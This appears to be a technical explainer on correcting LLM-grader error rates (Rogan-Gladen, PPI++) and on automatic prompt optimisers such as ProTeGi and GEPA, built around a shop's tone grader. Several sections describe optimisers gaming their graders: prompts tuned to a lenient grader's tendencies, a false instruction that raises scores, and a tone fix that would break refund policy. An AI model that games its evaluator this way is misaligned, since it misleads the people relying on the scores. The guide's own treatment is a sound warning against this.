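If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for it to qualify, and at 85% it qualifies only if exactly half the outputs fail. At 90%, it qualifies if the failure rate is between 17% and 83%. The shop's grader doesn't qualify at any failure rate. With a sensitivity of 75%, it would just qualify when people fail 20% of replies.

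Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none qualified, though stronger graders such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Even GPT-4.1-mini qualified on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, so whether a grader qualifies depends on the task as well as the model.

This comparison covers only Rogan-Gladen and human labels. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that when the labelled items are a random sample of the batch, PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect. They also prove that, for pass-or-fail labels and large samples, no standard method beats PPI++ with the best weight. In the shop's case, PPI++ with 200 labels is about as precise as 370 human labels alone.

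The saving is much smaller with a weak grader. Chen and colleagues used human votes on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, treated a random tenth of each pair's votes as the labelled set, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The graders' Youden's *J* was only 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. Each labelled set contained only 41 to 49 votes, but a standard calculation from those votes alone gives intervals about 23 to 26 points wide. Even with PPI++, the better of the two corrections, these graders seem to have added nothing to the human votes.

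Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, reports a more useful gain in estimating the share of a search engine's top four results that were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled ones cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as labelling 18 more queries would have. The model's judgements cost $946, but nearly all the gain came from the first 3,000 queries, so about the same result should have cost about $50. In a live system, 100 human labels and 8,400 model judgements were enough to rank three versions correctly, as a later test on customers confirmed. The model's judgements alone couldn't distinguish the versions.

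Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, note that gains from PPI++ are often small in practice. One reason they give is that PPI++ applies a single weight to predictions of very different quality. They propose using predictions only where they are informative. The shop might therefore rely on the cheerfulness grader and give little weight to the weaker blame grader.

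### When the error rates come from another model

The 26-point improvement depends on the grader having the same sensitivity and specificity on both prompts' replies. It may not, because the 70% sensitivity is an average over faults that the grader catches at very different rates. If the new prompt has removed the false cheerfulness and padding but left the implied blame, sensitivity will be closer to 50%, and the new prompt's true rate will be about 7% rather than 5%. Specificity matters even more. If it is 92% on the new replies instead of 95%, false alarms alone explain the whole 8%.

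Fiedler shows how badly this can go wrong. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The graders saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key gives each model's true accuracy. Fiedler estimated the graders' error rates on Qwen's answers, then used them to correct both models' scores. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology.

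| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw grader scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Gemma was better than Qwen, but the raw scores put it well behind, and the shared correction made the error worse. The 95% intervals after the shared correction lay entirely below zero, so a developer would have confidently chosen the wrong model. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction counted the extra rejections as errors by Gemma, then magnified their effect by dividing by *J*.

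Using separate error rates avoided the confident mistake, but the intervals were too wide to be useful, running from −64 to +53 points with Mistral Large. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the size. Fiedler concludes that when a grader is this poor, developers should weaken the claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable answer.

Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and checking whether the estimates clearly differ. In biology they did, so the check correctly indicated that the models shouldn't share a correction. In mathematics they didn't, but the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen (8.9 points with Mistral Large) when the models were practically tied. The check also requires labels for both models, so sharing a correction saves much less labelling.

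Reusing a grader's error rates can make a comparison less accurate even between successive versions of one product. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this with coding agents, whose work automated tests had already marked as right or wrong. Three graders judged 20 pairs of old and new versions, making 60 comparisons. Correcting the new version's score with the grader's error rates on the old version made the comparison worse in 59 of them, and the average error rose from 3.8 points to 19.5.

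If a change in the grader's error rates shifts the observed rate by δ, the corrected rate is wrong by δ/*J*. For these graders *J* was typically 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied the shift by roughly three to five. It also multiplies chance variation, so even in simulations where the grader's errors didn't depend on the version, it raised the average error by a factor of about 1.7, compared with about 5 for the real graders. The correction adds less error when the grader is better. For Claude Opus 5.5, which judged only part of the sample because of an outage, it raised the error from 3.5 points to 5.2. For the shop's grader, with a *J* of 0.65, it would multiply a shift by about 1.5.

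Graders also accepted more of the failed work from stronger agents than from weaker ones on the same tasks. If the same holds for tone, an improved assistant's remaining failures will be the ones that look most like good replies. This risk is greater if the developer has used the grader's scores to tune the assistant's prompt.

### When to collect new labels

Sensitivity and specificity describe a grader's performance on a particular kind of output, so the shop should measure them again when the grader or the assistant changes.

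| What changed | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| The assistant's model | Label a random sample of the new model's replies |
| The assistant's prompt | Label a random sample of replies from the new prompt |
| The grader's model or prompt | Run the new grader on the existing labelled replies, and label fresh ones if those replies helped to tune it |
| The mix of customer messages | Apply Rogan-Gladen for now, and label a small random sample to check the error rates |

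Checking a new grader takes less labelling than checking a new assistant because the human verdicts on the old replies are still valid. But if the shop revises the new grader after seeing its results on those replies, it needs fresh labels for the final check.

Some teams keep a fixed set of labelled outputs and rerun the grader on it regularly. This detects changes in the grader, such as an unannounced update to a hosted model. But as Li points out, it can't detect errors that the grader makes only on outputs from a new version of the model being graded, because the fixed set contains none of those outputs.

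### Spending a fixed labelling budget

The best way to use the human labels depends on whether the shop wants to know the failure rate of one batch or the grader's error rates for later use. For one batch, the agents should label a random sample of it and use PPI++. Having the grader score more outputs is rarely a substitute for human labels. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that look up documents before answering, found that when a grader wrongly accepted many bad outputs, large numbers of its verdicts couldn't replace a modest number of human labels.

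For error rates that the shop will reuse, the balance between passes and fails matters. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the narrowest Rogan-Gladen interval:

*m*(pass) / *m*(fail) ≈ (1/*y* − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

They suggest labelling about ten passes and ten fails first to get rough error rates, then using this rule to divide the remaining labels. For the old prompt, the rule gives 110 passes and 90 fails, which would cut the margin from 7.8 points to 6.5 with the same 200 labels. For the new prompt, it gives 165 passes and 35 fails, close to what the shop already has.

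The shop can't know which replies people will fail before they label them, but it can have them label a larger share of the replies that the grader failed, and then weight the results. Suppose the agents label 100 of the 1,250 replies that the grader failed and 100 of the 3,750 that it passed, and find 86 rude replies in the first group and 12 in the second. Each label in the first group represents 12.5 replies, and each label in the second represents 37.5. The grader therefore caught an estimated 1,075 rude replies and missed 450, a sensitivity of about 70%. Without the weights, the sensitivity would appear to be 88% (86 of 98).

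The same principle applies when a team uses the results so far to choose what to label next. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, weight each human comparison of two models by the inverse of the probability that it was chosen for labeling. In synthetic tests, their method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. They also prove that some random sampling must continue unless the grader is perfect, because without it nobody would discover the grader's errors on comparisons that people had stopped checking.

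Comparing two prompts is more efficient when people label both replies to the same message, since some messages are hard for any prompt. The grader may add little to such a comparison. With 80 tasks labelled for both versions, PPI++ narrowed Li's intervals by only about 5%.

The shop can collect 200 new labels, so the agents label both replies to 100 randomly chosen messages, without knowing which prompt produced each reply. If the true improvement is about 26 points, these labels alone will measure it to within 9 or 10 points. That is less precise than the 6 points from the old error rates, but it doesn't require the grader to have the same error rates for both prompts.

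## Using annotations to improve prompts automatically

While labelling the 200 replies, the three agents wrote 130 critiques, one for each fail verdict. The shop has used them to identify which faults occur. A prompt optimiser could also use them to rewrite the assistant's prompt, with methods much like those that tuned the grader's prompt.

Most optimisers repeat the same steps:

1. Run the current prompt on a batch of customer messages.
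2. Collect labels and critiques of the replies from people, graders or both.
3. Show a language model the prompt, the failed replies and the critiques, and ask what in the prompt could have caused the failures.
4. Have the model write several revised prompts.
5. Run each revised prompt on test messages and score the new replies.
6. Keep the best prompt, or the best few, and start again.

### From a critique to a line in the prompt

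The kettle reply shows how steps 2 to 4 might go.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Current prompt | "Refunds for damaged goods require a photograph." |
| Label and critique | Fail: "no apology, and this is the second broken kettle" |
| Model's explanation | The prompt states the rule about photographs but doesn't tell the assistant to respond to the customer's trouble first |
| New line in the prompt | "Before you ask for a photograph, apologise for the damage and mention any earlier problem the customer has had." |

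Given only the word "fail", the model could have produced other explanations, such as that the reply was too short, or that the assistant should have paid the refund without a photograph, which would break the shop's policy.

The critique doesn't show how general the new line in the prompt should be. A line about kettles would rarely help, while "show more empathy" could bring back the false cheerfulness and padding. Optimisers therefore write several versions and test them on other messages.

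### ProTeGi

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues turned these steps into an algorithm called ProTeGi in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023). In ordinary machine learning, a gradient shows how a small change to each of a model's parameters would affect its error, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. ProTeGi replaces the gradient with a written criticism of the prompt, and the parameter change with an edit that addresses the criticism.

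In each round, the researchers ran a prompt on 64 labelled examples and sorted its errors into groups of four. For each group, a model gave four reasons why the prompt might have failed, wrote one revision per reason, and paraphrased each revision twice. The researchers drew eight of the resulting candidates per starting prompt and carried the best four overall into the next round. Carrying several candidates forward, known as beam search, did slightly better than carrying one. On detecting jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules), the F1 score was 0.85 with beam search and 0.82 without it.

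Testing every candidate thoroughly is expensive, so ProTeGi concentrates on the promising ones. It next tests the prompt with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × √(log *t* / *N*),

where *Q* is the prompt's average score so far, *N* is the number of examples it has faced, *t* counts the rounds of testing and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for prompts with few tests, so a prompt that was unlucky early on gets another chance. With an average of 50 tests per prompt, this rule reached 0.85 on jailbreaks, while dividing the tests equally reached 0.77.

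Across four tasks (detecting jailbreaks, hate speech, false statements and sarcasm), ProTeGi improved on the starting prompt by 15.3% on average. Some edits replaced a vague instruction with a definition. For example, "Is the following text hate speech?" became a question about language that targets people for their religion, gender or other personal characteristics. Other edits made the prompt far too narrow. After a jailbreak attempt about child grooming went undetected, one edit narrowed the question to whether a message was related to child grooming. Test scores peaked after about three of the six rounds, possibly because later edits fit the training examples too closely.

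### Why tone needs a grader in the loop

The labels in those four tasks apply to the inputs. A comment is either hate speech or not, whichever prompt the classifier uses, so the same human labels can be used to score every candidate prompt. The shop's labels, however, apply to particular replies, and each new prompt produces new replies that nobody has labelled.

Having people score every candidate prompt would take too long. With ProTeGi's settings, a full round has 32 candidates. If each needed 25 labelled replies, the agents would have to label 800 replies per round. At a minute each, that is more than 13 hours' work for one person. In practice, people can supply the critiques in step 2, but a grader has to do most of the scoring in step 5. The optimiser then selects prompts that the grader scores highly, which is only useful as far as the grader agrees with the agents.

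### GEPA

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave the revising model more information, in the form of a trace. This is a text record of the whole run, including the assistant's reasoning, tool use and any notes from the evaluation, such as a list of failed criteria. A trace for the kettle reply might show that the assistant looked up the refund policy but never opened the customer's earlier order. The best fix would then be an instruction to check past orders, which the critique alone wouldn't reveal. The researchers note that people's written reasons for their ratings can also serve as feedback, but the paper's six benchmarks didn't use human judgements of the outputs.

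GEPA also records which candidate prompts score highest on each test example, and drops any candidate that another one matches or beats on every example. It then picks one of the remaining prompts to revise, with a probability proportional to the number of examples on which that prompt scores highest. Suppose prompt A does best on two of three customer messages and prompt B does best on the third, a complaint about sizing. GEPA would revise A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. An optimiser that always revised the best prompt overall would never build on what B does well.

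This rule made a large difference with the small model Qwen3 8B. Over four tasks, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when it always revised the best prompt and 5.1 with beam search. Across all six benchmarks, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 53.0 to 65.2 with GEPA and to 58.7 with MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser. Prompts GEPA tuned for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points, so a tuned prompt may still be useful after a change of model.

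### OpenAI's optimiser

OpenAI offered a version of this loop in its now-discontinued evaluation platform. The prompt optimiser needed at least three rows of data, each with a response and a human annotation or a grader's result. It then produced a new prompt, and OpenAI suggested generating new outputs, annotating them and optimising again. Three rows are far too few to show whether the new prompt is better.

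OpenAI advised developers to build a narrow grader for each property the prompt was failing on. It also told them to review every optimised prompt before using it, because a prompt that is better overall can still do worse on specific inputs.

In the OpenAI guide *Self-Evolving Agents*, Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the optimiser on an assistant that summarises documents about a drug, starting from the one-word prompt "summarize". They suggest stopping when more than 80% of outputs get positive feedback, when new rounds bring little improvement, or when the known faults are gone. The first rule would be of little use to the shop, whose assistant had an 80% pass rate before anyone changed its prompt. The guide's fully automated version replaces the human reviewer with four graders. It stops when it reaches a target score, such as 0.8, or alerts an engineer after a set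 number of attempts.

### What a critique adds to a label

The guide's sample annotations show that a critique can include information missing from its label. One output is rated "Good", but the reviewer also asks for the headings to be removed. An optimiser that saw only the rating would have a reason to keep them. Another output is rated "Bad", although the reviewer considers the information good and only wants bullet points.

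The shop's data has a similar complication, because 30 of the 130 critiques concern replies that the other two agents passed. These critiques may contain good ideas, but a prompt that satisfied every objection would be stricter than the shop's own standard. It would be sensible to tell the optimiser how many agents failed each reply.

It is harder to tell how much critiques improve the final prompt. In *What Should the Reflector See?* (September 2026), Zhou and Cheng studied the related question of which examples the revising model should read. They tested nine strategies on five datasets, using Qwen3.5-9B both to answer the questions and to revise the prompt. Each search ran for 20 rounds, and in each round the model wrote five candidate prompts, usually from groups of three examples. The table gives the average gain on new questions for five of the strategies. The last column excludes LiveBench-Math,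 where gains were unusually large.

| What the revising model saw | All five datasets | Without LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | +8.0 points | +1.5 |
| A balance of failures and successes | +7.5 | +2.3 |
| Examples at random | +3.6 | +1.2 |
| No examples, with a quick test of each candidate | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| No examples and no quick test | +1.4 | 0.0 |

Showing only failures gave the best results overall, but almost all of its advantage came from one dataset. On the other four, a model that saw no examples did as well as any in the table, provided that the optimiser tried each candidate on three questions before going further. These differences are small and come from one search per dataset, and an unchanged prompt could score about a point higher or lower when the researchers retested it. Still, testing the candidates seems to matter at least as much as explaining the errors.

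That result may not carry over to tone. A model can guess that a mathematics prompt should ask for careful working, but is much less likely to guess that this shop considers a bare request for a photograph accusatory. Critiques should therefore help more with a house style, but the study can't confirm this, because every dataset had an answer key and it didn't compare critiques with bare labels.

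The study does support OpenAI's warning about specific inputs. On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys constraints on its output, the failures-only strategy raised the average score from 30.0% to 32.3%. But 19.2% of the responses that had met every constraint no longer did. The shop should therefore rerun both the messages that the old prompt handled well and the ones it got wrong.

### Do the critiques work like gradients?

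In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct training answers with wrong ones. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they found no significant loss of accuracy on science questions, logic puzzles or arithmetic with invented operators. If written criticism worked like a gradient, criticism based on wrong answers would have made the prompt worse.

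Removing the training answers did significant harm only on the logic puzzles, and only when the optimiser accepted each new prompt without testing it. Asking a model to improve the prompt without giving it any data produced significant gains on the science questions and the arithmetic. After 100 rounds of training on consistently wrong answers, the model still hadn't learned them. The researchers conclude that optimisation mostly adds general advice, such as to reason in steps or keep within the length limit, and rarely draws on any particular question.

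One of their best prompts improved because of a mistake. In the logic puzzles, each character either lies or tells the truth, and occasionally the correct answer for a character is "unknown". A model criticising the answers wrongly wrote that one of these "unknown" puzzles had a definite solution. Over several steps, this error became a forceful instruction that the puzzles *always* have definite answers. The instruction was false, but it raised the assistant's accuracy because the assistant had been answering "unknown" far too often.

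An optimiser could find a similar shortcut for the shop. Many of the replies that fail for blame ask for proof, so a prompt that forbids the assistant to ask for photographs would probably improve the tone score, but it would break the refund policy. The score used to select the winning prompt therefore needs to include the shop's checks on accuracy and policy, even if the goal is to improve tone.

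The study doesn't show that wrong labels are harmless. When the optimiser tested candidates before accepting them, the researchers had only five runs per condition, so each comparison had a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect. In one exploratory test, wrong answers in the data used for *choosing* prompts lowered accuracy on the arithmetic. The tasks also differ from the shop's because Claude already knew how to do arithmetic and could do without correct answers, but it has no independent knowledge of what these three agents consider rude.

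### Choosing a winner from noisy scores

An optimiser that compares prompts on too few replies will often keep the worse one. Suppose one prompt would pass 80% of the time and another 85%, and the grader scores 20 replies from each. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 12 points, more than twice the real difference, so the worse prompt will score higher about a third of the time.

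Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, use this to explain why optimisation works on some tasks and fails on others. For *N* prompts with true success rates *p*ₙ on one question and *M* responses each, the expected spread of their measured scores is

(*N* − 1)/*N*² × Σ *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ)/*M* + (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ₙ − *p̄*)²,

where *p̄* is the average of the *p*ₙ. The first term is luck, which shrinks as *M* grows. The second is the real difference between prompts, and optimisation needs it to be large compared with the first. On IFBench it was, and optimisation worked. On competition mathematics, luck dominated and the scores stayed flat.

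Adding more questions can even make results worse. If different questions favour different prompts, the differences cancel out in the average and the prompts all score about the same. Gao and colleagues got better results on mathematics by training on just two questions, chosen because prompts differed most on them. They didn't test instructions about tone, but these may behave more like IFBench, since a line such as "apologise before asking for proof" should help with many messages.

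Picking the highest-scoring of many prompts also tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose 20 candidates would each pass 80% of the time. If the grader scores 100 replies from each and their results vary independently, the best candidate will appear to pass about 87%. The shop needs to test the winner on new messages to find out how much of its lead was luck. Across Zhou and Cheng's nine strategies, the average gain on IFBench was 10.7 points on the questions used to choose the prompt but only 2.9 on new ones. On a set of graduate-level science questions, a gain of 4.9 points became a loss of 1.7. On the mathematics datasets, gains were larger on the new questions, so some of these gaps probably reflect how hard each set was.

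Full tests also use the most compute in the loop. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (October 2026) proposed building a large pool of prompts first and testing only some of them in full. A new prompt enters the pool if it beats its parent on the three examples that led to the revision, and the optimiser can then revise it further without a full test. Once the pool holds 100 prompts, the optimiser tests 20 of them on the whole validation set and keeps the best.

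The researchers compared this with GEPA on five benchmarks and two models, using 20 full tests where GEPA had 30. With 300 validation examples, that means 6,000 scored answers instead of 9,000. Choosing the 20 prompts at random beat GEPA in eight of the ten comparisons. Choosing them with a small neural network that favoured prompts that looked promising or unusual beat GEPA in nine. The largest gain over the unoptimised prompt was 11.2 points. Each way of choosing beat the other five times, so neither was clearly better.

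Random choice also produced two prompts that did worse on the final test than the original prompt. The original was always among the 20 prompts that the optimiser tested, so both must have at least matched it on the 300 validation examples.

### Evidence on style and tone

All of these gains come from tasks where a program can compare the output with a known answer or a fixed rule. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) addresses a problem closer to the shop's. Its method starts with about 20 pairs of replies and a record of which reply in each pair was better. A model proposes principles that might explain the choices, the system checks them on other pairs, and another step turns the principles that pass into a prompt. The paper's seven datasets include replies to people in therapy and general requests for help.

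The researchers compared their prompts with direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning that makes preferred replies more likely, using up to about 1,000 pairs. On therapy replies, the compiled prompt won 65% of comparisons when the smallest of the three models proposed the principles. On general helpfulness, it won 58%. The researchers consider general helpfulness a poor fit for their method because preferences about so many kinds of request can't be reduced to a few rules.

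However, model graders judged the comparisons, and the choice of grader could reverse the result. With a different grader and the same settings, the prompt won only 29% of the comparisons on helpfulness. The researchers had checked their main grader on three other datasets, where it picked the preferred reply 60% to 70% of the time. They call this clearly above chance, but the 60% figure is 12 correct out of 20, and random guessing would get at least 12 right about a quarter of the time.

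The principles did capture some of what made a reply preferred. On 300 new pairs of therapy replies, a grader that counted how many principles each reply followed picked the preferred one 96% of the time, compared with 92% without the principles. But the prompt's performance depended heavily on how the principles were written. According to one grader, the prompt won 60% of its comparisons on therapy replies when the principles were written as a descriptive paragraph, and 11% when they were written as a numbered list.

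None of these studies had a panel of people compare the tone of replies from the old and new prompts. The evidence that optimisers raise scores is good, but it doesn't show that customers or support agents would notice a better tone. A shop that uses an optimiser would need to run its own comparison to find out.

### Prompts that suit one grader

An optimiser can also fit a prompt to the tendencies of the grader that scores it. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, studied this using open-ended questions from Swiss law exams. They ran ProTeGi twice for each of four models, once with a lenient grader (Qwen3-32B) and once with a strict one (DeepSeek-V3). Each run used 60 questions to find faults in the prompt and 240 to choose between prompts. Both graders then scored the final prompts on 2,541 other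 questions. The table shows the gain over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

| Model answering | Tuned with lenient grader: lenient score | Tuned with lenient grader: strict score | Tuned with strict grader: strict score | Tuned with strict grader: lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.45 | +7.17 | +3.40 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.20 | +3.50 | +2.79 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.51 | +3.92 | +4.72 | +3.21 |
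| Qwen3-235B | +6.74 | +12.06 | +5.97 | +5.77 |

Prompts tuned with the strict grader always gained less when the lenient grader scored them. For three of the four models, even the strict grader scored prompts tuned with the lenient grader higher than those tuned with the strict one.

The strict grader's feedback also led to prompts with prohibitions, such as "Avoid procedural tangents unless explicitly pertinent", and rules that fitted only one or two exam questions. One prompt listed which articles of the criminal code to leave out of a defamation case. The lenient grader's feedback led to general methods, such as identifying the type of question before choosing a structure. Elganayni and colleagues therefore recommend tuning with a lenient grader.

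The evidence does not fully support that advice. The two graders differ in size and maker as well as strictness, and the researchers ran each optimisation only once. Two of the four answering models also belong to the same family as the lenient grader. It is safer to conclude that a score from the grader that guided the tuning may overstate the improvement, and that a second grader can help reveal this.

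Scores from a second model-based grader are still not human judgements. The researchers read answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible, but these were the most favourable cases, and every improved answer was also longer. Combining graders during tuning didn't help much. When the researchers tuned one model's prompt on the lowest score from a panel of three graders, the panel's score rose by only 0.79 points and the strict grader's score fell by 0.78.

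### When the remaining faults are the invisible ones

Suppose an optimiser wrote the shop's new prompt and used the grader to choose between candidate prompts. The grader fails 8% of the new prompt's replies, and the corrected rate of about 5% assumes that the grader's sensitivity is still 0.70.

That assumption is doubtful here, because removing a fault that the grader misses doesn't raise a prompt's score, so those faults will tend to survive. If sensitivity on the new replies has fallen to 0.40, the correction formula gives

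(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.35, or about 9%.

Both cases look the same to someone who sees only the grader's results.

| Among 5,000 replies from the new prompt | Sensitivity still 0.70 | Sensitivity down to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Rude replies | 231 | 429 |
| Rude replies that the grader fails | 162 | 171 |
| Good replies that the grader fails | 238 | 229 |
| All replies that the grader fails | 400 (8%) | 400 (8%) |
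| Rude replies that the grader passes | 69 | 258 |

The new prompt would still be much better than the old one, whose true failure rate was about 31%. But it would produce nearly twice as many rude replies as the shop believed, and the grader would pass most of them.

In a more extreme case, the new prompt would remove every fault that the grader could catch and none of the others. The about 461 rude replies that the grader missed among the old prompt's 5,000 would remain, a true failure rate of 9%. The grader would fail only about 4.5% of the replies, all of them false alarms. The correction formula would give a rate just below zero, and the shop would conclude that it had eliminated rudeness.

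The shop can find out only from fresh, blind human labels on messages the optimiser never used. The 100 new-prompt replies the agents are already labelling give an unbiased but imprecise estimate. If they find nine rude replies, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 16%, so the shop still couldn't rule out the lower rate.

A more efficient check is to sample the replies that the grader passed, where the two cases differ most. In a random 150 of these, the agents would expect to find about two rude replies if sensitivity is still 0.70, and about eight if it has fallen to 0.40. The shop should mix in some replies that the grader failed, so that the agents don't start to assume every reply is fine.

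Annotators' critiques of any rude replies they find are especially useful for the next round of optimisation, because the grader could not have written those critiques.
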